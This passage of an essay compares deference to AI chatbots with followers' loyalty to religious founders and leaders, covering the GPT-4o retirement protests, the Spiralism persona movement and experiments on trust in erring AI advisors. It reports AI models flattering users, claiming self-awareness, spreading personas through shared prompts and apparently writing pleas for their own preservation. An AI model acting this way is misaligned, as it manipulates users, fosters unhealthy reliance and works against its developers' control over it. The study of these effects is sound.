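New questions are important for the first check because someone who already knows the right answer can keep rewording a question until the chatbot gives it, and then conclude that the original wording was to blame. This shows only that she can get the chatbot to give one answer she already knew. If the new wording also works on questions whose answers she looks up only afterwards, the excuse was probably sound.

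Even a true excuse can hide a pattern if people consider each error separately. A lawyer might blame her wording for the first case a chatbot invents, an old version of the chatbot for the second and a busy afternoon for the third. Each explanation may be reasonable, but if she lists the errors together, she will see that they all involve citations. She has probably heard that chatbots make up sources, so she can recognize each new error as another example. Polanyi thought the Azande lacked an idea that would let them connect their oracle's errors in this way. Jensen's sect, like the lawyer, had several excuses for its failed dates and could use a different one each time.

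Unreported failures distort the reputation of a good advisor in a less obvious way. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and people again keep quiet about 60% of the failures. Its apparent success rate rises only from 90% to about 96%, but its apparent error rate falls by more than half, from 10% to about 4%. A manager who relies on that error rate to decide how much checking to pay for will expect too few mistakes. The bias can also run the other way, because people enjoy sharing a chatbot's most ridiculous blunders. Members of a forum devoted to one model may hear mostly about its successes, while their sceptical colleagues hear mostly about its failures.

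Some questions people ask chatbots are as hard to check as the ones the Azande asked. A man who asks whether to leave his wife, and then leaves her, will never see how the marriage would have gone. If he is miserable a year later, he can decide that he left out something important when he described her, and nothing that happens afterwards is likely to prove him wrong. A programmer, by contrast, can run the code she is given and see whether it works.

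## What happens when a founder dies or an AI model is withdrawn

A group can lose the source it defers to even if that source has made no obvious mistake. Founders die, and developers retire AI models that people are still using. The best-documented model retirement is GPT-4o, which OpenAI made the default in ChatGPT in May 2024 and permanently withdrew in February 2026, despite protests from thousands of users. Scholars have studied religious movements that lost their founders for about a century, long enough to see which ones lasted and what became of their beliefs.

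### How charisma outlives a leader

Weber thought that charismatic authority exists in its pure form only while a movement is starting. For the movement to last, its members have to turn the founder's personal authority into offices, rules or tradition, which he called routinisation. They do this partly because followers want their community to continue and the leader's staff want secure positions and incomes, which they can't have while the movement depends on one person's inspiration.

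The founder's death forces the issue. Weber described six ways of finding a successor:

1. Followers search for someone who shows particular signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama.
2. They consult an oracle, draw lots or use some other form of revelation.
3. The founder names someone.
4. The founder's closest staff name someone, and the community accepts the choice.
5. The gift passes to a relative.
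6. A ritual transfers it, as when a bishop ordains a priest.

These methods change what people obey. A new Dalai Lama is supposed to have the gift himself, but a Catholic priest's gift belongs to his office, so he can be dull or even wicked and still say a valid mass. Once the gift belongs to the office, a movement no longer needs an extraordinary leader.

### Mormons, Hare Krishnas and Lubavitchers

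When a mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saints, in an Illinois jail in June 1844, his followers had to choose among several claimants. The historian D. Michael Quinn later counted eight methods of succession that had some basis in Smith's words or actions. At a meeting on August 8, Sidney Rigdon, Smith's senior counsellor, offered to act as the church's guardian, but most of those present voted for the Twelve Apostles, a council led by Brigham Young that already ran the missions and much of the church's business. Many later recalled that Young had taken on Smith's voice and appearance as he spoke, but historians have found no clear record of this from the time. Members may therefore have recognised Young's charisma only after they had accepted his authority.

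Smith had taught in private that men could have several wives. Young's church made the doctrine public in 1852, and a later president, Wilford Woodruff, renounced new plural marriages in 1890, when the federal government was seizing church property. Other members rejected both Young and plural marriage, and in 1860 some of them made Smith's son the president of a separate church. Leaders decided each church's position on marriage, and the two churches took opposite positions despite having the same founder. Young's church also settled on a rule that the longest-serving apostle becomes president, which makes another succession contest unlikely.

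The Hare Krishna movement had a governing body and written instructions from its founder when he died, but neither prevented a long dispute. A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada founded the movement in New York in 1966 and accepted every initiate as his own disciple. In July 1977, seriously ill, he signed a letter naming eleven senior disciples to initiate people on his behalf. He died that November. The eleven then became gurus in their own right, with the governing body's approval, and each took charge of a different part of the world. New members had to revere their regional guru as a representative of God.

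Several of these gurus broke their vows or left in disgrace. In 1987, under pressure from other senior disciples, the governing body abolished the exclusive territories and allowed many more people to initiate disciples. Dissenters still argue that the letter made the eleven only deputies, so Prabhupada remains everyone's guru. His instructions were clear about the last months of his life, but his followers could read them in two ways after he died.

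Lubavitch, a Hasidic Jewish movement based in Brooklyn, never replaced its leader, the seventh rebbe Menachem Mendel Schneerson, who died in June 1994 with no children and no named successor. Many of his followers believed that he was the Messiah. Simon Dein, a British psychiatrist and anthropologist who did fieldwork among Lubavitchers in Stamford Hill, London, found that believers explained Schneerson's 1992 stroke by saying that the Messiah had to suffer. After Schneerson died, some expected him to rise from the dead, while others held that he was still alive but hidden.

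No council ruled on which of these beliefs was correct. The movement's central organisation distanced itself from the public campaign to proclaim Schneerson the Messiah, but could not end it. Emissaries continued to run schools and synagogues in his name, whatever they believed. Some followers still seek his advice by slipping a written question into a volume of his published letters and reading the page it lands on as his answer. They still defer to him after his death, and their method works much like the oracles that the Azande and the Mambila consulted. Readers can apply the letters to questions that Schneerson never considered.

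### Groups that ended

All three movements survived, which makes them a biased sample. Other claimants to Smith's place were less successful. Rigdon started his own church, which fell apart within a few years. James Strang behaved much more like Smith than Young did. He reported a visit from an angel, dug up metal plates and translated them, and had himself crowned king on an island in Lake Michigan. Former followers shot him in 1856. He lived for several weeks but named no successor, and mobs drove his people off the island. Only a small remnant of his church survived. Young, the best-organised of the rivals, fared better than Strang, who reported the most visions, but mob violence was partly responsible for the difference.

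An organisation can also outlive its beliefs. At Oneida, a commune in New York State, all the men were considered married to all the women. The founder, John Humphrey Noyes, fled to Canada in 1879 to avoid arrest. Members gave up group marriage that summer, and in 1881 they turned the commune into a company, which became famous for silverware. Someone who measured survival by the organisation's financial accounts would have missed the end of the religion.

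In a 1991 essay on what happens when prophets die, Melton argued that a founder's death seldom destroys a new religion. In his view, most new religions that fail do so within about ten years, because they attract too little interest or their founder organises them badly. Founders' deaths look so harmless partly because many weak groups have already collapsed by then, and those that remain are unusually durable. Survivorship bias probably also hides some small groups that dissolved when their founder died.

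### Voters who lost a leader

Followers may stay attached to a dead leader without any routinisation. The political scientist Caitlin Andrews-Lee argues that this happened with supporters of Juan Perón, who dominated Argentine politics from the 1940s until his death in 1974, and Hugo Chávez, who governed Venezuela from 1999 until his death in 2013. In her account, voters' bonds with these men became a lasting political identity that stayed personal and emotional and that later politicians could revive. Carlos Menem in the 1990s and Néstor and Cristina Kirchner in the 2000s won power as Peronists, although Menem sold off state companies and the Kirchners took some back.

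Andrews-Lee tested part of this in survey experiments with supporters of the two movements. She described fictional candidates to them, randomly varying whether a candidate evoked the founder and whether the candidate offered bold policies. These cues strengthened people's attachment to the movement and their support for the candidate, and the random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the cues caused this. But people responded within minutes of hearing about an imaginary politician, so the experiments can't show whether a real successor would keep their support when the policies disappointed them.

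She also finds that founders' chosen successors usually do badly, partly because leaders like Chávez avoid grooming strong rivals. Chávez publicly chose Nicolás Maduro in December 2012. According to official results, Chávez had won the October election by about 11 percentage points, and Maduro won the one held after Chávez's death by about 1.5. The politicians who later revived Peronism came to power on their own during crises, without Perón's endorsement, and imitated his style.

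### Scientists who lost a leading figure

The best measurements of the effects of a leader's death come from science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' small research fields with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. Relative to the comparison fields, the number of papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by about a fifth, while the number by everyone else rose by about 8%.

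The number of papers published in a field may hardly change after its star scientist dies. If the star's collaborators had been publishing 25 papers a year and outsiders 75, the collaborators would now publish about 20 and the outsiders about 81, for a total of 101. But the outsiders' additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars controlled grants or journals when they died, so direct obstruction explains little of the change. Azoulay and his colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. Outsiders entered less readily where the star's collaborators were closely knit or held influential positions.

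Scientists can defer to a colleague without being devoted to them, and the study suggests that some of this deference was keeping good ideas out of the field. The study is also much more convincing than any study of a single sect, because its comparison fields show roughly what would have happened if the star scientist had lived.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user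 had chosen. Wu also reports that OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13, 641 days after the model's release.

GPT-4o had a record of flattering its users, and OpenAI had rolled back one update for that reason. The company presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. One of its technical staff, who posts as roon, wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Officials in a religious movement rarely talk this way about its founder.

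Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts with the hashtag on X, which came from only 381 accounts. They found signs of relational attachment, such as calling the model a friend, in about 27% of posts. About 13% showed instrumental dependency, meaning people had built their work around GPT-4o, and 6% showed both. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and described losing it without notice as a huge blow.

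Lai also argues that the way OpenAI removed the model turned private grief into a public campaign. Posts complaining of lost choice tended to use the language of rights, as in "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." But Lai identified both by applying word lists to the same posts, so the analysis can show only that they occur together. People who already thought in terms of rights may have been more likely to describe the change as coercion.

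### What the protesters wanted

Wu collected a much larger sample of 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting spiked in August, rose again around later changes to the model and was heaviest around the retirement in February. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, which classified 57,419 as clear enough to interpret. Of those, 22,879 included an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes.

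| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's manner or the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Attachment is the most common reason, as in Lai's study, but less dominant than the press coverage of grieving users might suggest. The last row, which includes help with decisions, is the closest to deference and has the smallest share. People can love a chatbot's company without acting on its advice, and neither study measured how often users had followed GPT-4o's answers.

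The protesters directed most of their anger at the company. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and in 42% they asked it to restore or keep the model. In a fifth, they objected to interference with the model's behaviour, such as the switching in sensitive conversations. Followers of a dead founder sometimes turn on his organisation in the same way, accusing it of corrupting a teaching they still believe. The Hare Krishna dissenters made this kind of complaint about the eleven gurus.

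Only 2.3% of the interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu infers that the protesters cared more about whether anything could replace the model than about how to switch. That is plausible for the people who kept posting, but the figure doesn't count anyone who moved happily to Claude or Gemini without posting about it. One post that Lai reproduces reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini."

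When five AI models and one human sorted a trial set of 200 posts, they agreed moderately well about the main reasons, but Wu has not yet tested the sorting of topics or demands in the same way. The OpenAI employee who wished the model dead wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the private messages begging him to save it. If people also used it to write their public posts, some of the emotional language in both studies came from the model. The 6,270 accounts amount to only about one for every 140,000 people who used ChatGPT each week in February 2026.

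### Whether the new models were colder

Succession disputes are often about whether the heir has the founder's gift. Researchers can give an old language model and its successor the same test while the old one still runs, which nobody could do with Joseph Smith and Brigham Young. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They wrote 14 emotional conversations about problems such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager's self-harm, and ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

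The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83, a difference small enough to be chance. The score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, but the score for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28 because the newer model more readily gave advice that should come from a professional. In the early part of the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for detecting the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy.

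The evidence does not support a claim this strong. Scores near the top of the scale leave little room for differences, and automated judges can give high scores to soothing phrases. The user's ten messages in each conversation were scripted, so they could not reproduce months of shared jokes and habits. Keeman and Keeman also tested the smallest model of the new generation instead of GPT-5 itself. Their result does count against the simple claim that OpenAI had removed empathy from its models. But if charisma comes from followers' recognition, a successor can match the founder on every test and still fail to win them over.

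### Spiralism after GPT-4o

Some users treated GPT-4o as something closer to a prophet. In about April 2025, people on Reddit began to report that their chatbots had "awakened". The chatbots would take on personas with their own names and manners, claim to be self-aware, and talk about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of growth and unity among AIs. The researcher Adele Lopez named this quasi-religious movement Spiralism. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), she manually checked what she estimated were hundreds, if not thousands, of possible accounts. The vast majority of the cases she found seemed to have started with GPT-4o.

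Believers also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files describing a particular persona so that its user can recreate it elsewhere. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 report also by Lopez, says that users transferred personas to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude. In about 30% of cases, the persona and its user started a project, such as a manifesto, a forum or a campaign for AI rights. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases across several social media sites at one point in 2025, and warns that the number is uncertain.

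Sources differ on which withdrawal of GPT-4o was followed by a decline in Spiralism. Lopez wrote in 2025 that it declined noticeably after the model's removal that August, and that many users went back to posting about their earlier interests. In March 2026 she said that about half of the accounts she had been tracking had since stopped posting about the Spiral. TechRepublic, summarising a report by The Verge, says that posts fell sharply after the final retirement in February 2026, and that about half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. Both figures may well come from the same count, with one giving the accounts that stopped and the other those that continued. Both originate with Lopez, who has not published a list of the accounts or a rule for choosing them.

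It is also hard to know how much of the decline the withdrawal caused. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025, yet the decline apparently continued, perhaps because the company had changed the model or its safeguards, or because people were getting bored. Internet enthusiasms often fade within a year. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow similar accounts whose chatbot stayed available, as Azoulay and his colleagues did with scientific fields whose star researchers were still alive.

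Lopez compares the more harmful personas to parasites that use people to spread. In the discussion below her 2025 post, one critic objected that this leaves out what the users believe, like describing Christianity as a text that gets itself copied without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Lopez replied that most of these users took Spiralism at least somewhat seriously and felt special for being part of it. Users' beliefs matter for predicting what they do after a model is withdrawn. A user who believes that a conscious friend is about to die has a strong reason to save a spore and carry it to another company's model, while someone who just enjoyed the conversations can enjoy new ones.

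### How far a model resembles a founder

Unlike most founders' deaths, the withdrawal of an AI model is someone's decision. Users knew who had withdrawn GPT-4o and could demand it back, so their grief quickly turned into protest. Perón's removal is a closer parallel than his death. The Argentine military overthrew him in 1955, and the new government made it a crime to display his picture or publish his name. His supporters stayed loyal for the eighteen years before he returned and became president again. GPT-4o's first absence lasted only days. Users learned from its return that complaining could work, which may help explain why so many complained again in February.

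A model can't name its successor, but its developer can choose one. OpenAI chose GPT-5 much as Weber's fourth method describes, in which the founder's staff choose a successor and the community accepts the choice. At first, users had no chance to accept it, because ChatGPT switched them automatically. If the Mormon and Hare Krishna cases are a guide, people who already control the organisation have a large advantage in a succession dispute. An AI developer has an even larger one. Young's opponents could leave with the Book of Mormon and found their own church, but nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of GPT-4o. In Wu's sample, about 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for lasting preservation or independent use, including release of the model so that people could run it themselves. Users of an open model can keep the old version indefinitely if they reject the new one, which makes a lasting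 split much more likely.

The developer can also change a model while keeping its name. When ChatGPT began switching models in the middle of conversations, users could not easily tell which one had answered them. They may therefore argue about whether they are still talking to the model they trusted. Believers seldom have to ask that kind of question about a founder's published words. Prabhupada's disciples, for example, argued over what a letter meant, but they all had the same letter. The founder studies barely cover this kind of hidden change, which may be more common than withdrawal.

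The founders had also led their movements for much longer. Smith led his church for 14 years, Prabhupada led his movement for 11 and Schneerson led his for more than 40, whereas GPT-4o was available for less than two. Its admirers had a hashtag and some forums, but they had no property or paid officials and were not raising children in a shared faith. By Melton's reasoning, their movement was at the age when most new religions fail, so the famous survivors are a poor guide to its chances. Groups that broke up early would be a better guide, but scholars know the least about them.

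Andrews-Lee's findings may apply better to AI models, because they concern personal attachment and do not depend on a strong organisation. They suggest that a new model could win over some of GPT-4o's admirers if it had a similar manner and was impressive in its own right. A rival company could try this as easily as OpenAI could, just as Menem needed no endorsement from Perón. The finding about star scientists applies only in part. Outsiders held back from a star's field while the star was alive, but GPT-4o never kept Google or Anthropic out of the market. But in a forum devoted to one model, members who had hesitated to praise a competitor might speak more freely once the model was gone.

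Users can also change advisors far more easily than believers can change religions, and this may leave their deference to AI intact. CivAI quotes a person who had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic, challenged the claims, and when the user confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had only been trying to please. The user asked every AI involved whether any of it had been real. All of them replied, in essence, that it had been a performance, and the user believed them. Lopez points out that the confession was probably another case of a chatbot telling someone what they seemed to want to hear.

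## How users respond in experiments when an AI advisor is wrong

In experiments, researchers can control how accurate an AI advisor is, let it make mistakes, and record whether people follow its next answer. They can also compare how people respond under different conditions, which nobody can do for a one-time event like the withdrawal of GPT-4o. To judge whether people overreact or underreact to an error, we first need to know how much it should lower their trust.

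### What one error should do to trust

Suppose an advisor gets either 95% or 70% of answers right, and a user is 90% sure that she has the better one. Of 1,000 users in her position, about 900 have the better advisor, and 45 of them will see it get the first question wrong. The other 100 have the worse advisor, and 30 of them will see an error. So 45 of the 75 users who see an error have the better advisor, and the user's confidence should fall from 90% to 60% if she sees one.

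This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. Each error divides the odds that she has the better advisor by six, because the worse one errs six times as often. Each right answer multiplies them by only about 1.36 (95 divided by 70), so it takes about six right answers to offset one error.

| What the user has seen | Chance that she has the better advisor | Accuracy she should expect |
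|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 92.5% |
| One error | 60% | 85% |
| Two errors | 20% | 75% |
| Ten right answers, then one error | 97% | 94% |

She can lose a lot of confidence in the advisor and still have no reason to stop deferring. If she would get 70% of the questions right by herself, she does at least as well by following even the worse advisor. If she would get 80% right, she should drop the advisor after two early errors but not after one. This assumes that the questions are of one kind and the errors are unrelated. An invented legal citation should lower her trust in the advisor's other citations much more than her trust in its recipes.

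The user also has to notice the errors. Suppose the advisor is 70% accurate and she notices one in five of its errors. Of 100 answers, 30 are wrong, but she notices only 6, so the advisor looks 94% accurate and she will be almost certain that she has the better advisor. An advisor that is 90% accurate would look worse to her if she noticed all its errors. If she knew she was missing four errors in five, she could allow for it, but then an answer that looked right would be only weak evidence that the advisor was good. She would need about 35 such answers, instead of six, to offset one error she noticed.

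Outcome feedback removes this problem. It is timely information from a source other than the advisor about whether the advice was right. One example is the pharmacist's warning to the patient whose chatbot had approved taking two medicines together.

### Advisors that were right, half right or always wrong

In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how much outcome feedback matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The advisor was usually a chatbot that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed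 with the participant, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

| Final question | Outcome feedback | Switched, if the chatbot had always been right | Switched, if it had been right half the time | Switched, if it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
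| Participant was sure, and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant was sure, and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Participant was sure, and right or wrong (Experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to get feedback or not, whereas they ran the first two experiments at different times.

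Feedback helped a great deal, but many people still trusted a bad advisor too much. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times out of four, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. Participants were barely sure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%. But with only two possible answers, disagreement from an advisor that was always wrong should have made participants surer of their own.

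The 67% in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer, of which they had been 95% sure on average, because the chatbot argued against it. Deferring was reasonable, since feedback had just shown them that two of their four previous confident answers were wrong, while the chatbot had been right every time. It led them to a false answer because the researchers had arranged for the chatbot to become unreliable without warning.

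Some of the switching was persuasion rather than deference, since an argument may convince people whoever makes it. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues gave some participants in Experiment 3 only a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. The chatbot's arguments therefore seem to have caused much of the switching, although its record mattered with or without them.

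People sometimes rejected a chatbot's false answer without becoming more sceptical of the chatbot. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. But those who had heard only falsehoods were no more sceptical in the final conversation than the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. The Azande similarly rejected a packet of poison without doubting the oracle.

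### Human advisors, flattery and the limits of the design

Experiment 4 compared the chatbot with human advisors, and all participants received feedback. Across all the conversations, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. Past errors reduced deference to the chatbot more than to human advisors. In the final conversation, 90% followed a chatbot that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors. Still, participants followed a chatbot that had been right half the time about as often as a person who had always been right.

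This result doesn't show that people would take a chatbot's word over a pharmacist's, because the human advisors were other participants defending answers that the researchers had assigned them. About half the time, they had rejected the answer they were assigned. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when they had the right answer, they often supported it with nonsense, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

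When the chatbot flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high, after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. But they didn't randomly assign flattery, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already seemed easy to convince. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. People still followed GPT-5 very often, so a chatbot evidently doesn't need flattery to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted the chatbot better, but those who said they knew a lot about the subject did not.

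The experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. The first three used students at one American university, nobody was paid for correct answers, and each person had only five short conversations in a single session. The chatbot was also told what to argue, whereas in everyday use its errors are usually accidental. Jones and colleagues think accidental errors might be even more persuasive. Participants got either complete and authoritative feedback or none, while most people get something in between. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job learns almost nothing about whether the advice was good.

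### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots, the best-known finding about machine errors was that people forgive them less readily than they should. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver whose satnav picks a slow route. She may stop trusting it in similar situations, although she would forgive the same mistake in herself.

Five studies with nearly 2,400 participants tested whether people avoid a statistical model after seeing it err. In the first, people acted as business school admissions officers and used application details to predict how well real students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others saw only their own forecasts, both their own and the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide their bonus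 for the next ten students. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts.

That result is harder to defend as good judgement than a simple loss of trust would be, because these people had seen evidence that the model was better. But the task put the model at an unusual disadvantage. A forecast of a student's exact rank is nearly always off by some amount, so people who watched the model saw it miss repeatedly. They also had to let it make all ten decisions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three later studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Someone who gets a draft letter from a chatbot can change any word of it, which may be one reason chatbot errors put people off less.

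In 2019 Jennifer Logg and her colleagues reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings can be reconciled, because Logg's participants were mostly judging advice from an algorithm they had not seen fail, while Dietvorst's lost confidence after watching one err. Jones and colleagues found both tendencies in a single experiment, in which people followed the chatbot readily at first and less readily once feedback exposed its errors.

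Later researchers have proposed reasons for algorithm aversion other than intolerance of mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several, including tasks that seem subjective or emotional, ethical worries about high-risk decisions, and difficulty seeing how an algorithm reached its result. It also reviews remedies, such as giving people a choice of algorithm or presenting the algorithm as one that considers each person individually. Chatbots already respond to the details people give them and will explain any answer on request, though the explanation may be wrong too.

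### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that people often adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They call this cognitive surrender and distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

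In the first experiment, some participants could ask a chatbot for help with any puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

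Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was false. People who happened to get more of the faulty answers were not significantly less confident. They received no feedback, so they had little reason to be.

The 80% figure probably exaggerates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, so it may have only confirmed a mistake that some participants would have made without it. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a fairer measure of the harm, though it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot.

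In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. This differs from algorithm aversion, in which people reject good and bad advice alike. The participants seem to have started checking the chatbot's answers, which they could do because anyone can solve these puzzles with enough thought.

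The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) varied the money separately. Its five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked details that their chatbot almost always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

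In the third of these five experiments, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants stood to win or lose ten cents on each answer, those with the chatbot consulted it a little less and got 17% right, still well below what people managed without it. Money helped only slightly, which suggests that feedback accounted for much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment. The comparison is rough, though, because Shaw and Nave used puzzles that people could work out, while this experiment asked about details they had to remember, such as the colour of a uniform.

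In the last experiment, the chatbot's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in many search engines. With no money at stake, only 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% among people who saw no AI answer. This makes unnoticed errors more likely, because people who might otherwise have admitted they didn't know and looked the answer up have no reason to do so once they have read a plausible one.

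These experiments with brain-teasers and film trivia don't show how often employees accept a chatbot's errors at work. Both teams chose questions on which the wrong answers would be tempting or the chatbot would fail, and Marcoccia and colleagues state that they were not trying to measure how accurate AI advisors usually are. Shaw and Nave's results may still be significant for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents them.

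### How people revise their view of an advisor

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, directly tracked what people think of an AI advisor after it errs, which is a separate question from whether they follow a wrong answer. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI for three tasks, with ten questions in each. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

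The researchers had also asked people beforehand how much a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate from the replies how far each person's estimate should move. Someone who starts at 80%, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, should drop to about 73% after one error. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at about 76%.

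This average was misleading. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis by the same researchers, found that 67% of the estimates did not change from one question to the next, and that the rest moved almost exactly as far as Bayes' rule required. So the typical participant usually kept her estimate and sometimes revised it fully, rather than making half the required revision each time. She revised it most often when the outcome was far from what she had expected.

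People who leave their estimate unchanged may still have changed their minds. They may round to the nearest ten, or not bother to move a slider by two points, and Biswas and colleagues say that their data can't separate these cases from real stubbornness. Some of the stubbornness was probably real, though, because by the end of a task, the people who never changed their estimate were off by about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for everyone else. An average can also hide this kind of split in a survey of real users. If trust falls by five points on average after a scandal, everyone may have become slightly warier, or a few people may have given up on the advisor while the rest carried on as before.

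People also carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. A person who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because the AI's accuracy on grammar had nothing to do with its accuracy on pictures. But the participants couldn't have known that, and it is sensible to expect some connection when one system does both jobs. So the patient who gets bad advice about medicines may become a little more doubtful about the chatbot's recipes. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study of a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. If this happens with chatbots, an error by one could also reduce deference to others.

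A person may think an AI has made a mistake simply because it disagrees with her. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which someone who was already almost certain got contrary advice from an AI and barely changed her mind. When the paper compared each person with herself and allowed for differences between tasks, how often she adjusted her view on the next task differed from other cases by less than one percentage point, which could have been chance. Without those adjustments the gap was larger, with people changing their view in 11% of cases on the next task and 22% of other cases. Most of that gap probably arose because some people are often certain and seldom listen to advice.

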